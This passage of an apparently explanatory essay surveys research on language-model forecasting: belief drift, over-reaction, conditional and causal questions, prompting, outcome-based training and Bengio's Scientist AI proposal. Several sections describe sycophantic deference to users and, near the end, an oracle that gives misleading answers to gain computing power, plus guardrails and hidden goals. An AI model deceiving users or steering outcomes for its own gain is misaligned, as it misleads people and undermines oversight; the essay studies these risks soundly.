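The no-drift rule makes it possible to test updating without knowing the ideal answer or waiting for the outcome. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason through forecasting questions, debates on values and decisions on academic papers. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning at each step and estimated how strongly it supported the proposition, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line

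change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

M is zero for an ideal updater. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on debates about values. At 0.037, two forecasts that start 50 points apart move about 2 points further apart with each step of reasoning. Models that argued against a copy of themselves showed no consistent drift on forecasting questions.

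A positive M could have explanations other than entrenchment. A model that starts with cautious probabilities near 50% and moves to accurate ones further from 50% would also have a positive M, but its error would be in the early figures. GPT-4o may also have inferred rising confidence only because the argument became more explicit. However, He and colleagues found that larger drift was associated with worse Brier scores, even after they controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of question. This supports entrenchment as the explanation for the models they tested, all of which are now old.

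Random error in measuring beliefs has the opposite effect. If an earlier belief is measured too high by chance, the next change will look like a fall. When such error makes up a tenth of the variance in the earlier beliefs, a perfect updater appears to have an M of −0.1, which looks like over-reaction. The positive scores from He and colleagues may therefore understate the drift, and negative scores need a correction like the one *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applies.

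A model's probabilities can also drift without new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and read its token probabilities at each step. Its earlier answers contained no new evidence about the world, yet on the example they plot, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over the first five or so answers before settling down. Starting the list with five answers from separate chats removed most of the shift. Asking a model "and what do you think now?" in the same chat may therefore change its forecast for no good reason.

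### Over-reaction and deference

Economists test for over-reaction by asking people to forecast a series of numbers in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast for the next is 2 above average. People tend to forecast something higher, as if the shock would last. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model. When the model raised its forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high, most of all when shocks faded quickly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), smaller models made the same mistake, while large models' forecasts implied a ρ close to the true value.

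The same forecaster can over-react to new evidence in one setting and under-react in another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people forecast the next day's demand for a product. When demand is stable, the latest surprise is pure noise and should get a weight of 0. When demand is unstable, the right weight is 0.94. Models, like people, gave the surprise too much weight when demand was stable and too little when it was unstable. This is what would happen if they always adjusted by a moderate amount, without working out how informative the surprise was.

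A user's opinion is another kind of evidence that a model can misjudge. Suppose the shipper replies to a 30% forecast of lateness with "That seems low to me". If she knows the port, she may be much more likely to say this when the shipment will be late, in which case the forecast should rise. But if she says it about every forecast, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%. Models are known to defer to users too much, a tendency called sycophancy. Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment hints at this in probabilities, since a user's gut feeling of 70% was among the remarks that most disturbed the model's answers. He et al. suggest using their regression to measure sycophancy but don't do so. One could test for it by having users object to forecasts at random and checking whether the forecasts move towards the users' views. Any average movement would be an error, because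 a random objection contains no information.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely A is if B happens. The forecaster who expects to go to 43% after a hint from the governor should also answer 43% when asked in January how likely a cut is given a hint. A conditional forecast is in effect a plan for updating, and comparing it with the later forecast shows whether the forecaster followed it. The two may differ for a good reason, because people seldom learn B and nothing else. For example, a shipper who hears that the dockworkers have voted to strike may also hear that the strike will last only two days.

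Conditional forecasts are also useful while a forecaster is still working out a probability. One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has the model estimate the probability of an event, think of two or three related statements, and estimate the probability again assuming each statement is true. The averaging rule can be used to check the replies. If the model gives 20% for a cut, 28% for a hint, and 43% for a cut after a hint, those figures imply 11% for a cut without a hint. If the model gives a different figure for that case, at least one of the four is wrong.

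Models seem to have done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports this result from a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, but gives no scores or model names, so the size of the gap is unclear. To Alexander, the models seemed to misunderstand the concept in some way. One possible mistake is to give the chance that both events happen. In the example of the dockworkers' vote, the chance of lateness given a strike was 55%, but the chance of both a strike and a late arrival was half that.

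The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters on these questions, but expected them to improve gradually. The Institute was preparing a new test. Such tests need many questions, because nobody can score a conditional forecast when the condition doesn't come true. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund traders in that case.

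### Conditional and causal questions

Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not tell people what they want to know. Alexander's example is a question asked in 2025: if the Democrats win the 2026 election, is the economy more likely to be bad in 2027? The answer could be yes because a bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the Republican president's party and then continue into 2027. That wouldn't mean a Democratic victory harms the economy.

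Here are some invented figures in which the winner has no effect at all:

| Economy before the election | Probability | Democrats win | Bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Good | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If the Democrats win, there is a 70% chance that the economy was already bad, so the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If they lose, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 38%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the 24-point gap as the effect of the election result would be misled. To find that effect, the forecaster has to compare a win with a loss while holding the earlier economy fixed, and the difference is then zero in each row of the table.

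Alexander describes how an AI forecaster could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for a program. The method works only if the variables include everything important that affects both the election and the later economy. They should also leave out consequences of the election, such as a new tax law, because holding those fixed would hide part of the election's effect. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tells customers in its software guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* to use a separate function when they control the condition, such as which vendor to pick. That function forecasts the outcome of each choice as a causal question.

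Checking causal forecasts is difficult because an election happens only once. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute's solution is to use *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can save a game and replay it from the same point many times. Suppose a model has to forecast whether a city will fall if its ruler declares war. For the conditional question, the researchers would count how often the city fell in replays where the ruler happened to declare war. For the causal question, they would make the ruler declare war in every replay and count again. The two frequencies can differ because rulers may be more likely to declare war when their cities are already in danger. When they do, a good forecaster should give a different probability for each question.

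Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but Alexander argues that the gaps between a model's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. This is uncertain, because a model can learn *Freeciv*'s fixed rules, while much of its training text about elections and economies confuses correlation with cause.

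## Building a forecaster by imitating human judges

Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, weigh the arguments on both sides, state a probability and revise it as news arrives. Much of the early research tried to get language models to work the same way. Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, gave models search and simulation tools, compared their forecasts with people's, and concluded that language models with the right tools "can indeed think and adapt like humans".

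The human-imitation framing behind that conclusion combines three claims. The descriptive claim is that pre-training teaches a model to reproduce human writing, including the forecasts in it. The normative claim is that a model should handle uncertainty as a good human judge does, and the evaluative claim is that it succeeds when its forecasts match people's. Someone could accept the first claim without the other two, because developers can train a pre-trained model further to forecast differently from people.

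### What a text predictor copies

A language model straight out of pre-training tends to give the kind of probability people write. But it is trained to predict the next token in text that includes careless forecasts and novels as well as analysts' notes, so it doesn't favour a careful forecaster's answer unless the prompt suggests that a careful forecaster is writing.

Early models' forecasts were biased in ways that had little to do with the events. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,007 forecasts from twelve models on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The forecasts averaged 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg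 and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite bias on a different set of questions. Its models tended to guess that events would not happen, which is often right on many question sets and requires no knowledge of the events. The resemblance to human bias is therefore loose and seems to vary with the model and the questions.

If a model can write in many voices, a user might hope to get better forecasts by asking it to write a scene with an excellent forecaster. An earlier experiment encouraged this idea, because GPT-4 was good at naming award winners when it wrote a story about a family watching the ceremony. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested the idea with twelve models and 334 Metaculus questions. One prompt asked for a forecast directly. The other described the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock as never wrong and asked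 for a script in which they discuss the event on the day the question resolved. The models saw the same news summaries in both cases.

The fictional version worsened the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.135 to 0.199. Eleven of the twelve models did worse with it, and the exception, Qwen3-235B, improved only from 0.192 to 0.187. On 130 further questions, o3's score worsened less, from 0.138 to 0.154, and two of the twelve models did better with fiction. One likely reason most models did worse is that a writer can make the experts in a script sound convincing without working out what will happen.

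### Advice written for people

People usually apply the normative claim by writing it into the prompt. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the "ten commandments" of superforecasting from a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, which include breaking a hard problem into parts and balancing under- and over-reaction to evidence. GPT-4 scored 0.17 and Claude 2 scored 0.22. With a shorter prompt, they had scored 0.15 and 0.21 on the same questions, though the researchers hadn't designed the experiments to compare the two prompts.

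Schoenegger, Tetlock and two colleagues made that comparison properly in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They added one instruction at a time to a plain request for a probability, and tried 37 such prompts with four models on 100 ForecastBench questions. Here are some of the estimated effects, where a negative change is an improvement:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
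|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only two of the 37 prompts differed significantly from the plain request, and both made the forecasts worse. One was the Bayesian prompt. A simpler analysis also found small but significant gains from the two instructions about base rates.

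One prompt, which came from experienced human forecasters, has a model think of related statements and estimate the event's probability given each one. In a follow-up with 18 longer prompts and six models, it was the only one with a significant effect, raising the Brier score by 0.023. A prompt that had the model list reasons for and against, adapted from an earlier forecasting system, made almost no difference.

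With the Bayesian prompt, the models' forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Moving forecasts further from 50% without better information makes them less accurate. The models probably went wrong in estimating the likelihoods, as Murphy's agent did. They all date from 2024 and had no access to news, so the experiment provides little evidence about late-2026 systems that reason at length without a special prompt. It does suggest that describing a good human habit in a prompt may not be enough to help a model.

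### A system built on the human routine

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known early system of this kind, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They first asked 14 models for forecasts with simple prompts. The best model scored 0.208 on 914 questions, while the human crowds on the forecasting websites scored 0.149.

Their system first had a model write search queries about the question and its sub-questions, which for an election might cover polls, campaign finances and economic indicators. News services returned articles, and a cheaper model rated their relevance from the title and first 250 words. The system summarised the useful ones and passed on the 15 most relevant summaries. Because it retrieved only articles published before a chosen date, the researchers could test it on past events.

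GPT-4 then restated the question, added background information from its training, and gave arguments for each outcome. It weighed these arguments to reach a first estimate, then checked whether the estimate was over- or underconfident and compared it with historical base rates. Tetlock recommends roughly the same procedure to people.

The researchers ran the system repeatedly on 3,762 older questions and collected 73,632 forecasts with their reasoning. They kept the forecasts that scored better than the crowd's and used some of them to fine-tune another version of GPT-4. Selecting forecasts this way can teach a model to be overconfident. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time and the crowd correctly says 70%. Whenever such an event happens, a forecast of 99% beats the crowd, so the selected examples include many overconfident forecasts that scored well by luck.

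To limit this, the researchers discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining one with the crowd's. If the crowd's forecast was 70%, the highest forecast they would keep was 85%, which became a training target of 77.5%. No training target could therefore differ from the crowd's forecast by more than 7.5 points. About 13,000 forecasts passed, and the researchers trained the model on the 6,000 most recent.

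For each new question, the system took three forecasts from ordinary GPT-4 and three from the fine-tuned version, and combined them with a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the influence of outliers. It scored 0.179, much closer to the crowd's 0.149 than any model given a simple prompt. Without the fine-tuned version it scored 0.186, and without the news search as well it scored 0.206, almost the same as the best simple prompt. So the news search accounted for most of the improvement and fine-tuning for a little, while the elaborate reasoning instructions and the averaging added hardly anything by themselves.

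Unlike the crowd, the system rarely gave low probabilities, even when the evidence had become decisive. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught GPT-4 to hedge. The system did best relative to the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure.

Commercial scaffolds still follow the same outline, with more searching and several copies of the model working at once. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander cites an estimate from Metaculus that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate was about nine months old when he cited it, and several people in the field told him it was too low.

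### Averaging and shared errors

Averaging is another method borrowed from research on people, and its benefit follows from simple algebra. Let several forecasters give probabilities q with mean m, and let the outcome be y. Then

average of (q−y)² = (m−y)² + average of (q−m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the difference equals the variance of those forecasts. For example, if three forecasters say 30%, 50% and 70% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.277, while the squared error of their mean forecast is 0.25. Averaging does not remove an error that all the forecasters share.

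Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of their twelve models on each question. It scored 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of a crowd drawn from 925 people. The difference wasn't significant, but with 31 questions the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so a crowd of models isn't necessarily better than its best member. Taking the median also didn't remove the lean towards "yes" that most of the models shared.

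In their second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median and invited them to revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's median would have done significantly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. Averaging was therefore more accurate here than imitating a thoughtful judge who hears a second opinion and explains how much weight it deserves, though such a judge is an appealing model to copy.

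### Learning from how much people disagree

An average forecast of 60% deserves more trust when twenty forecasters all say 60% than when their figures run from 20% to 95%. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* learns from how widely the forecasts vary. It is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that takes a question and another model's stated probability as input. It returns a curve showing how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is for that event.

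The curve is a mixture of five beta distributions. A beta distribution with parameters α and β has a mean of α/(α+β), and multiplying both parameters by the same number greater than 1 makes it narrower without changing the mean. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is much narrower. The calibrator's forecast is the mean of the whole curve, and the curve's variance measures the forecast's uncertainty.

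Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the logarithmic loss between the mean and the outcome. It is the same for Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20), so in practice outcomes can't teach the calibrator how wide the curve should be. The other loss compares the curve with a histogram of human forecasts:

Σ h log(h/c)

where h is the share of human forecasts in each narrow range of probabilities and c is the share that the curve gives to that range. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. Metaculus publishes the spread of its users' forecasts. Polymarket publishes only prices, so the researchers used the spread of each price over time, which is a weaker measure of disagreement.

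They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the model stated it | 0.146 |
| After a standard correction based on past outcomes | 0.129 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes only | 0.128 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 |
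| Human crowd | 0.061 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which requires only a record of outcomes. Adding the human forecasts improved the score by a further 0.001 to 0.003 for each of the seven models tested. The crowd scored much better, partly because it had news that appeared while the questions were open, which the calibrator did not have.

The calibrator's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions. On 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, it improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228, while the standard correction worsened it to 0.251. The width of the calibrator's curve also predicted errors more reliably than the models' verbal statements of confidence.

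The researchers then deliberately corrupted the human forecasts in the training data. Moving every forecast halfway towards 50% raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.126 to 0.157, which is worse than leaving the model's forecasts uncorrected. Adding 10 percentage points to every human forecast gave a score of 0.137. The calibrator learned these errors even though it was also learning from outcomes. This was a stress test, since the real human forecasts were far more accurate than the models', but it shows that a calibrator can pick up errors shared by the people it imitates.

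### Training on what happened

Every resolved question also has an outcome, and developers can reward a model for predicting that directly. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did so with an open model of 14 billion parameters. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and paired each with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The model made several attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability p. If y is the outcome, the reward was

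−(p−y)²

which is the negative of the Brier score. Training made the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of worse ones less likely.

Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, but the crowd gives them a 70% chance. A model that copies the crowd perfectly will also forecast 70%, and will score 0.01 worse per question on average than the best possible forecast. The outcome reward is highest on average at 80%, so training on it rewards the model for moving from the crowd's forecast toward 80%. Such training can therefore make a model more accurate than the people it imitates, and the room for improvement is greatest where people share the same errors.

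The drawback of training on outcomes is that each outcome carries little information. In the same example, the frequency observed over n comparable questions has a variance of 0.16/n around the true 80%, while the crowd's squared error is 0.01. The observed frequency is therefore more accurate, on average, only when n is greater than 16. Real questions are seldom so alike, so training on outcomes takes thousands of them, and human forecasts can be better training targets when data is scarce.

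Noisy outcomes also caused problems for GRPO, a popular training algorithm that divides each attempt's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries forecasts of 0.90 and 1.00. If the event happens, 1.00 gets 0.01 more reward. If it doesn't, 0.90 gets 0.19 more. On average 0.90 is better, because 0.1 × 0.19 is larger than 0.9 × 0.01. After the division, however, whichever forecast got the higher reward always gets +1 and the other −1, so training pushes the model towards 1.00 nine times out of ten. On the test questions, 39% of the model's forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 1 with the division, compared with 8% without it.

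The researchers also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because it memorised the outcomes when they repeated questions. They trained their best version on about 100,000 additional program-generated questions and averaged seven of its forecasts per question. It scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for market prices. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. In a simulation that bet on every question, it made $52 on stakes of $433, almost entirely on questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 cents. So it had some information that the prices lacked, though the prices were more accurate overall.

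*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Qwen3-32B. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, and it outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. When the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator paper tested the trained model on its own questions, the gain depended on where the questions came from. The trained model scored 0.137 on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, better than the original Qwen3-32B's 0.158, but 0.258 on Kalshi questions, worse than the original's 0.238. OpenForecaster-8B, a smaller model trained on outcomes from a larger and more varied set of questions, outperformed its original version in both tests. Outcome training may partly teach a model the patterns of a question set, such as how often the answer is "no", which was the outcome for 83% of events in the calibrator's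 main test set.

Other recent work makes the training more like actual forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day about future events. It stores each forecast with the steps that led to it, waits for the outcome, and then computes the reward and updates the model. The outcome can't leak into the training data because it doesn't exist when the model answers. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent that chooses its own searches. The reward is one minus the squared error of the final probability, so a search affects the reward only through the forecast it leads to. The questions come from Polymarket, excluding those priced below 10 or above 90 cents at the time of the forecast, where traders had nearly settled on an answer.

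It is still hard to tell which steps of a long search deserve credit for a good forecast. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) ask developers to report which actions receive credit. They also note that nobody had tested any of these outcome-trained models with real money or in a tournament against experts.

### Matching people and adding to what they know

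Human forecasts are a useful baseline for evaluating models. A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were, because a forecaster can score very well by answering only easy ones. Scoring models and people on the same questions solves this problem. But that doesn't mean a model should be built to give the same forecasts as people.

A model can be a worse forecaster than a crowd and still improve the crowd's forecasts. Suppose the crowd gives 50% on every question in a set, while the true chance is 60% for half of them and 40% for the rest. A model distinguishes the two groups but is badly overconfident, forecasting 90% for the first and 10% for the second. Its expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the crowd's 0.25. Moving the crowd's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's gives 60% and 40%, which score 0.24. A model that copied the crowd exactly would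 score better than this one, but combining its forecasts with the crowd's would not improve them.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the general rule. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing forecast, and let e be the existing forecast minus the outcome. The most that a fixed shift towards or away from the model can improve the average Brier score is

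(average of d × e)² / (average of d²)

In the example this is 0.04²/0.16, or 0.01. A model helps when its disagreements with the crowd line up with the crowd's mistakes. On 4,974 questions, the best of four open models had a Brier score about 25% worse than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods, but adding the models improved those forecasts by 3.35%. The models helped more on questions where few people had traded or made forecasts. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first, the possible gain from combining them fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. It is therefore better to get a model's forecast before showing it the existing one.

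The case for imitation is stronger for explanations. Alexander asked a FutureSearch forecaster how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it gave 7%, with four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's schedule left little time for trials and approval, people might not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness, and nobody measures the rate of colds well enough to confirm that it had halved. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A reader who knows about vaccines can dispute the first reason and adjust the forecast.

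Rewarding outcomes alone doesn't preserve readable reasoning. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, one version of the model began mixing Chinese and English in its reasoning and writing fragments of nonsense, while still producing usable probabilities. The researchers had to add penalties for gibberish and for missing explanations. Even then, a readable explanation might not describe how the model reached its probability.

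Whether imitation also limits accuracy depends partly on how predictable the world is. Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, a model that copied the best human teams would lose little accuracy. But their limit would apply to every training method, whereas the limit in the system of Halawi and colleagues came from its training data, which allowed a gap of at most 7.5 points between the model and the crowd. Training on outcomes removes that second limit. As of the 2025 experiment, it had not yet produced a model as accurate as market prices, and even if it had, Bengio and colleagues' safety objection to imitation would remain.

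## Predicting what is true rather than what people would say

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If you ask a language model what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, it can repeat this belief or answer that nothing much happens. Pre-training favours whichever answer is more common in the training text, and for a popular misconception that may be the false one.

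Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely to follow the question in the training text. Other errors come from learning the text badly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. A model that predicts text better should make fewer mistakes like this, but it may repeat popular misconceptions more often.

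To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models tended to do worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", a larger one answered that the mirror shatters into a million pieces, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the largest GPT-3 because, when writing about half of the questions, the researchers dropped those it consistently got right. But larger models in other families also did worse, and larger models did better on control questions of the same form that involved no misconception, so imitation probably explains much of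 the result.

Newer models have long since replaced all of these. Lin and colleagues recommended further training with a goal other than imitating web text, and developers now do this in post-training. But rewarding answers that people like can make a model sycophantic. Rewarding forecasts that match outcomes avoids both imitation and sycophancy, but it only works for questions whose answers become known. For example, nobody may ever establish whether a bank's directors knew in January that it was short of cash.

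### Recording claims as claims

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would estimate what is true even on questions like that. It is the latest version of Scientist AI, which LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing.

The first step, called epistemic contextualization, is to change the training data. A program would rewrite every source as statements that are certainly true. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record only that the society stated this in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" would also become records of who said them. The program would write something as a plain fact only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a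 proven statement.

Hypotheses also take the factual form. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" can be a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and the system has to estimate. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" a probability of 0.05. The Predictor is trained toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a broad prior and applying Bayes' rule to the entire dataset.

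Suppose the claim that a bank can't repay its depositors has a prior probability of 1%, and ten people post it. If each person checked independently and was twice as likely to post if the claim was true, the ten posts multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to 91%. If nine of them copied the first, the ten posts only double the odds, and the probability is 2%. In both cases, the ten posts are grounds for a text predictor to predict an eleventh. To estimate whether the claim is true, the Predictor also has to infer why people wrote the first ten.

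A second trained component, the Explainer, generates statements that might help the Predictor. For every claim in the data, it must include the statement that the claim is true, and here it might add that nine of the writers copied the first. The Predictor then estimates how likely these statements are and averages over the possibilities. Suppose the question is whether the bank will close by Friday. The Predictor gives closure an 80% chance if the bank can't repay its depositors and a 1% chance if it can. If there is a 2% chance that the bank can't repay them, the probability of closure is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.6%. A user can see the intermediate statement and dispute it.

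Bengio and colleagues assume that the truth of a claim will usually be a good explanation of why people make it, since one fact can account for what many unconnected people write. This is plausible for claims about the weather in Montreal. It is less plausible when nearly everyone repeats the same mistake and no measurement contradicts it. The posterior would probably be wrong in those cases too. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and they call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on what effect the answers will have.

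### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can be accurate for bad reasons. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, and then loses on purpose. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier researchers had assumed an AI oracle would learn from rewards for correct predictions. An oracle that maximised such rewards over the long run might give misleading answers now to get more computing power, or to make the world simpler and easier to predict.

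His remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or is expected to happen, when people use its answers. Developers fix the dataset before training begins. They may not even choose between saved versions of the network by comparing how well their forecasts did after release. They can add what they observe after release to the dataset, but only for a later training run.

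Turtel and colleagues' outcome training seems compatible with this rule, because their questions had already resolved, so the model's forecasts could not affect the answers. A system that forecasts live events and learns from the results would break the rule if people acted on its forecasts before the events resolved.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, because training rewards it for matching the evidence about those consequences, not for causing any particular result. The rule is meant to prevent hidden goals by removing what would lead training towards them. A complicated plan requires many well-aimed outputs, which training is unlikely to produce unless something rewards partial progress.

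Such a Predictor would also have no preference against harm, so a scaffold checks its answers before releasing them. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then asks it how likely some specified harm is if the user sees that figure, and how likely it is if the user doesn't. Suppose the answers are 30% and 1%. The difference in log-odds is

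log(0.30/0.70) − log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3.7

If this exceeds a threshold people have set, the scaffold withholds the 55%. This check is the guardrail. It pursues a goal, but one written in code that people can inspect.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Even if the posterior is a safe target, training might stop at a predictor that differs from it in a harmful way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

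P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

We can sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the distribution that training starts from, when the network's connections have random strengths. Training can multiply the dangerous share of any band by at most C, so after training that share is at most C × R in every band. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it is also at most C × R.

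If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem rules out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on R and C, which the authors acknowledge nobody can compute directly in practice.

They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 users it would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

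The authors call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A single fault, such as underestimating every psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors, and predictors with that fault may not be especially rare. The design requires some weight on questions about harm, so training would penalise the fault, but how strongly is unknown. The authors accept in the appendix that their argument weakens if the harmful errors lie where they barely affect the loss.

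The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail will miss it and the theorem will not count it. The theorem has to assume that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, because many releases could each pass the check and still add up to a serious risk. The analysis does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, prompts designed to fool the system, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. The arguments for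 accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow without limit.

The largest gap is in the first step. The proposal lists what the contextualization program must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Someone has to build a program that can sort billions of sentences into facts and claims. If it marks a false claim as a fact, the Predictor treats that claim as certain.

### Objections and planned experiments

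Outside mathematics and science, almost everything in the data would be a claim, so the Predictor might never learn to use the factual form on subjects such as history or psychology. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim, which gives the Predictor practice in all of these subjects. They assume this works but say the assumption needs testing. One test is whether the Predictor answers consistently when a statement is paraphrased or translated.

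Practice may not be enough, because the meaning of the factual form could shift. When an audience member asked about the hardest part of the programme after the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio answered that the meaning of the latent statements might drift, and that he could not completely rule this out. For example, "X is true" might come to mean something like "a well-informed person would say X", and the system would again be predicting what people say. The 2026 paper's reply is that a wrong meaning would fit the measurements, proofs and contradictory claims less well than the right one. That works against crude misreadings, but the opinions of well-informed people agree with the evidence nearly everywhere, so this drift would be hard to detect except where those people are wrong.

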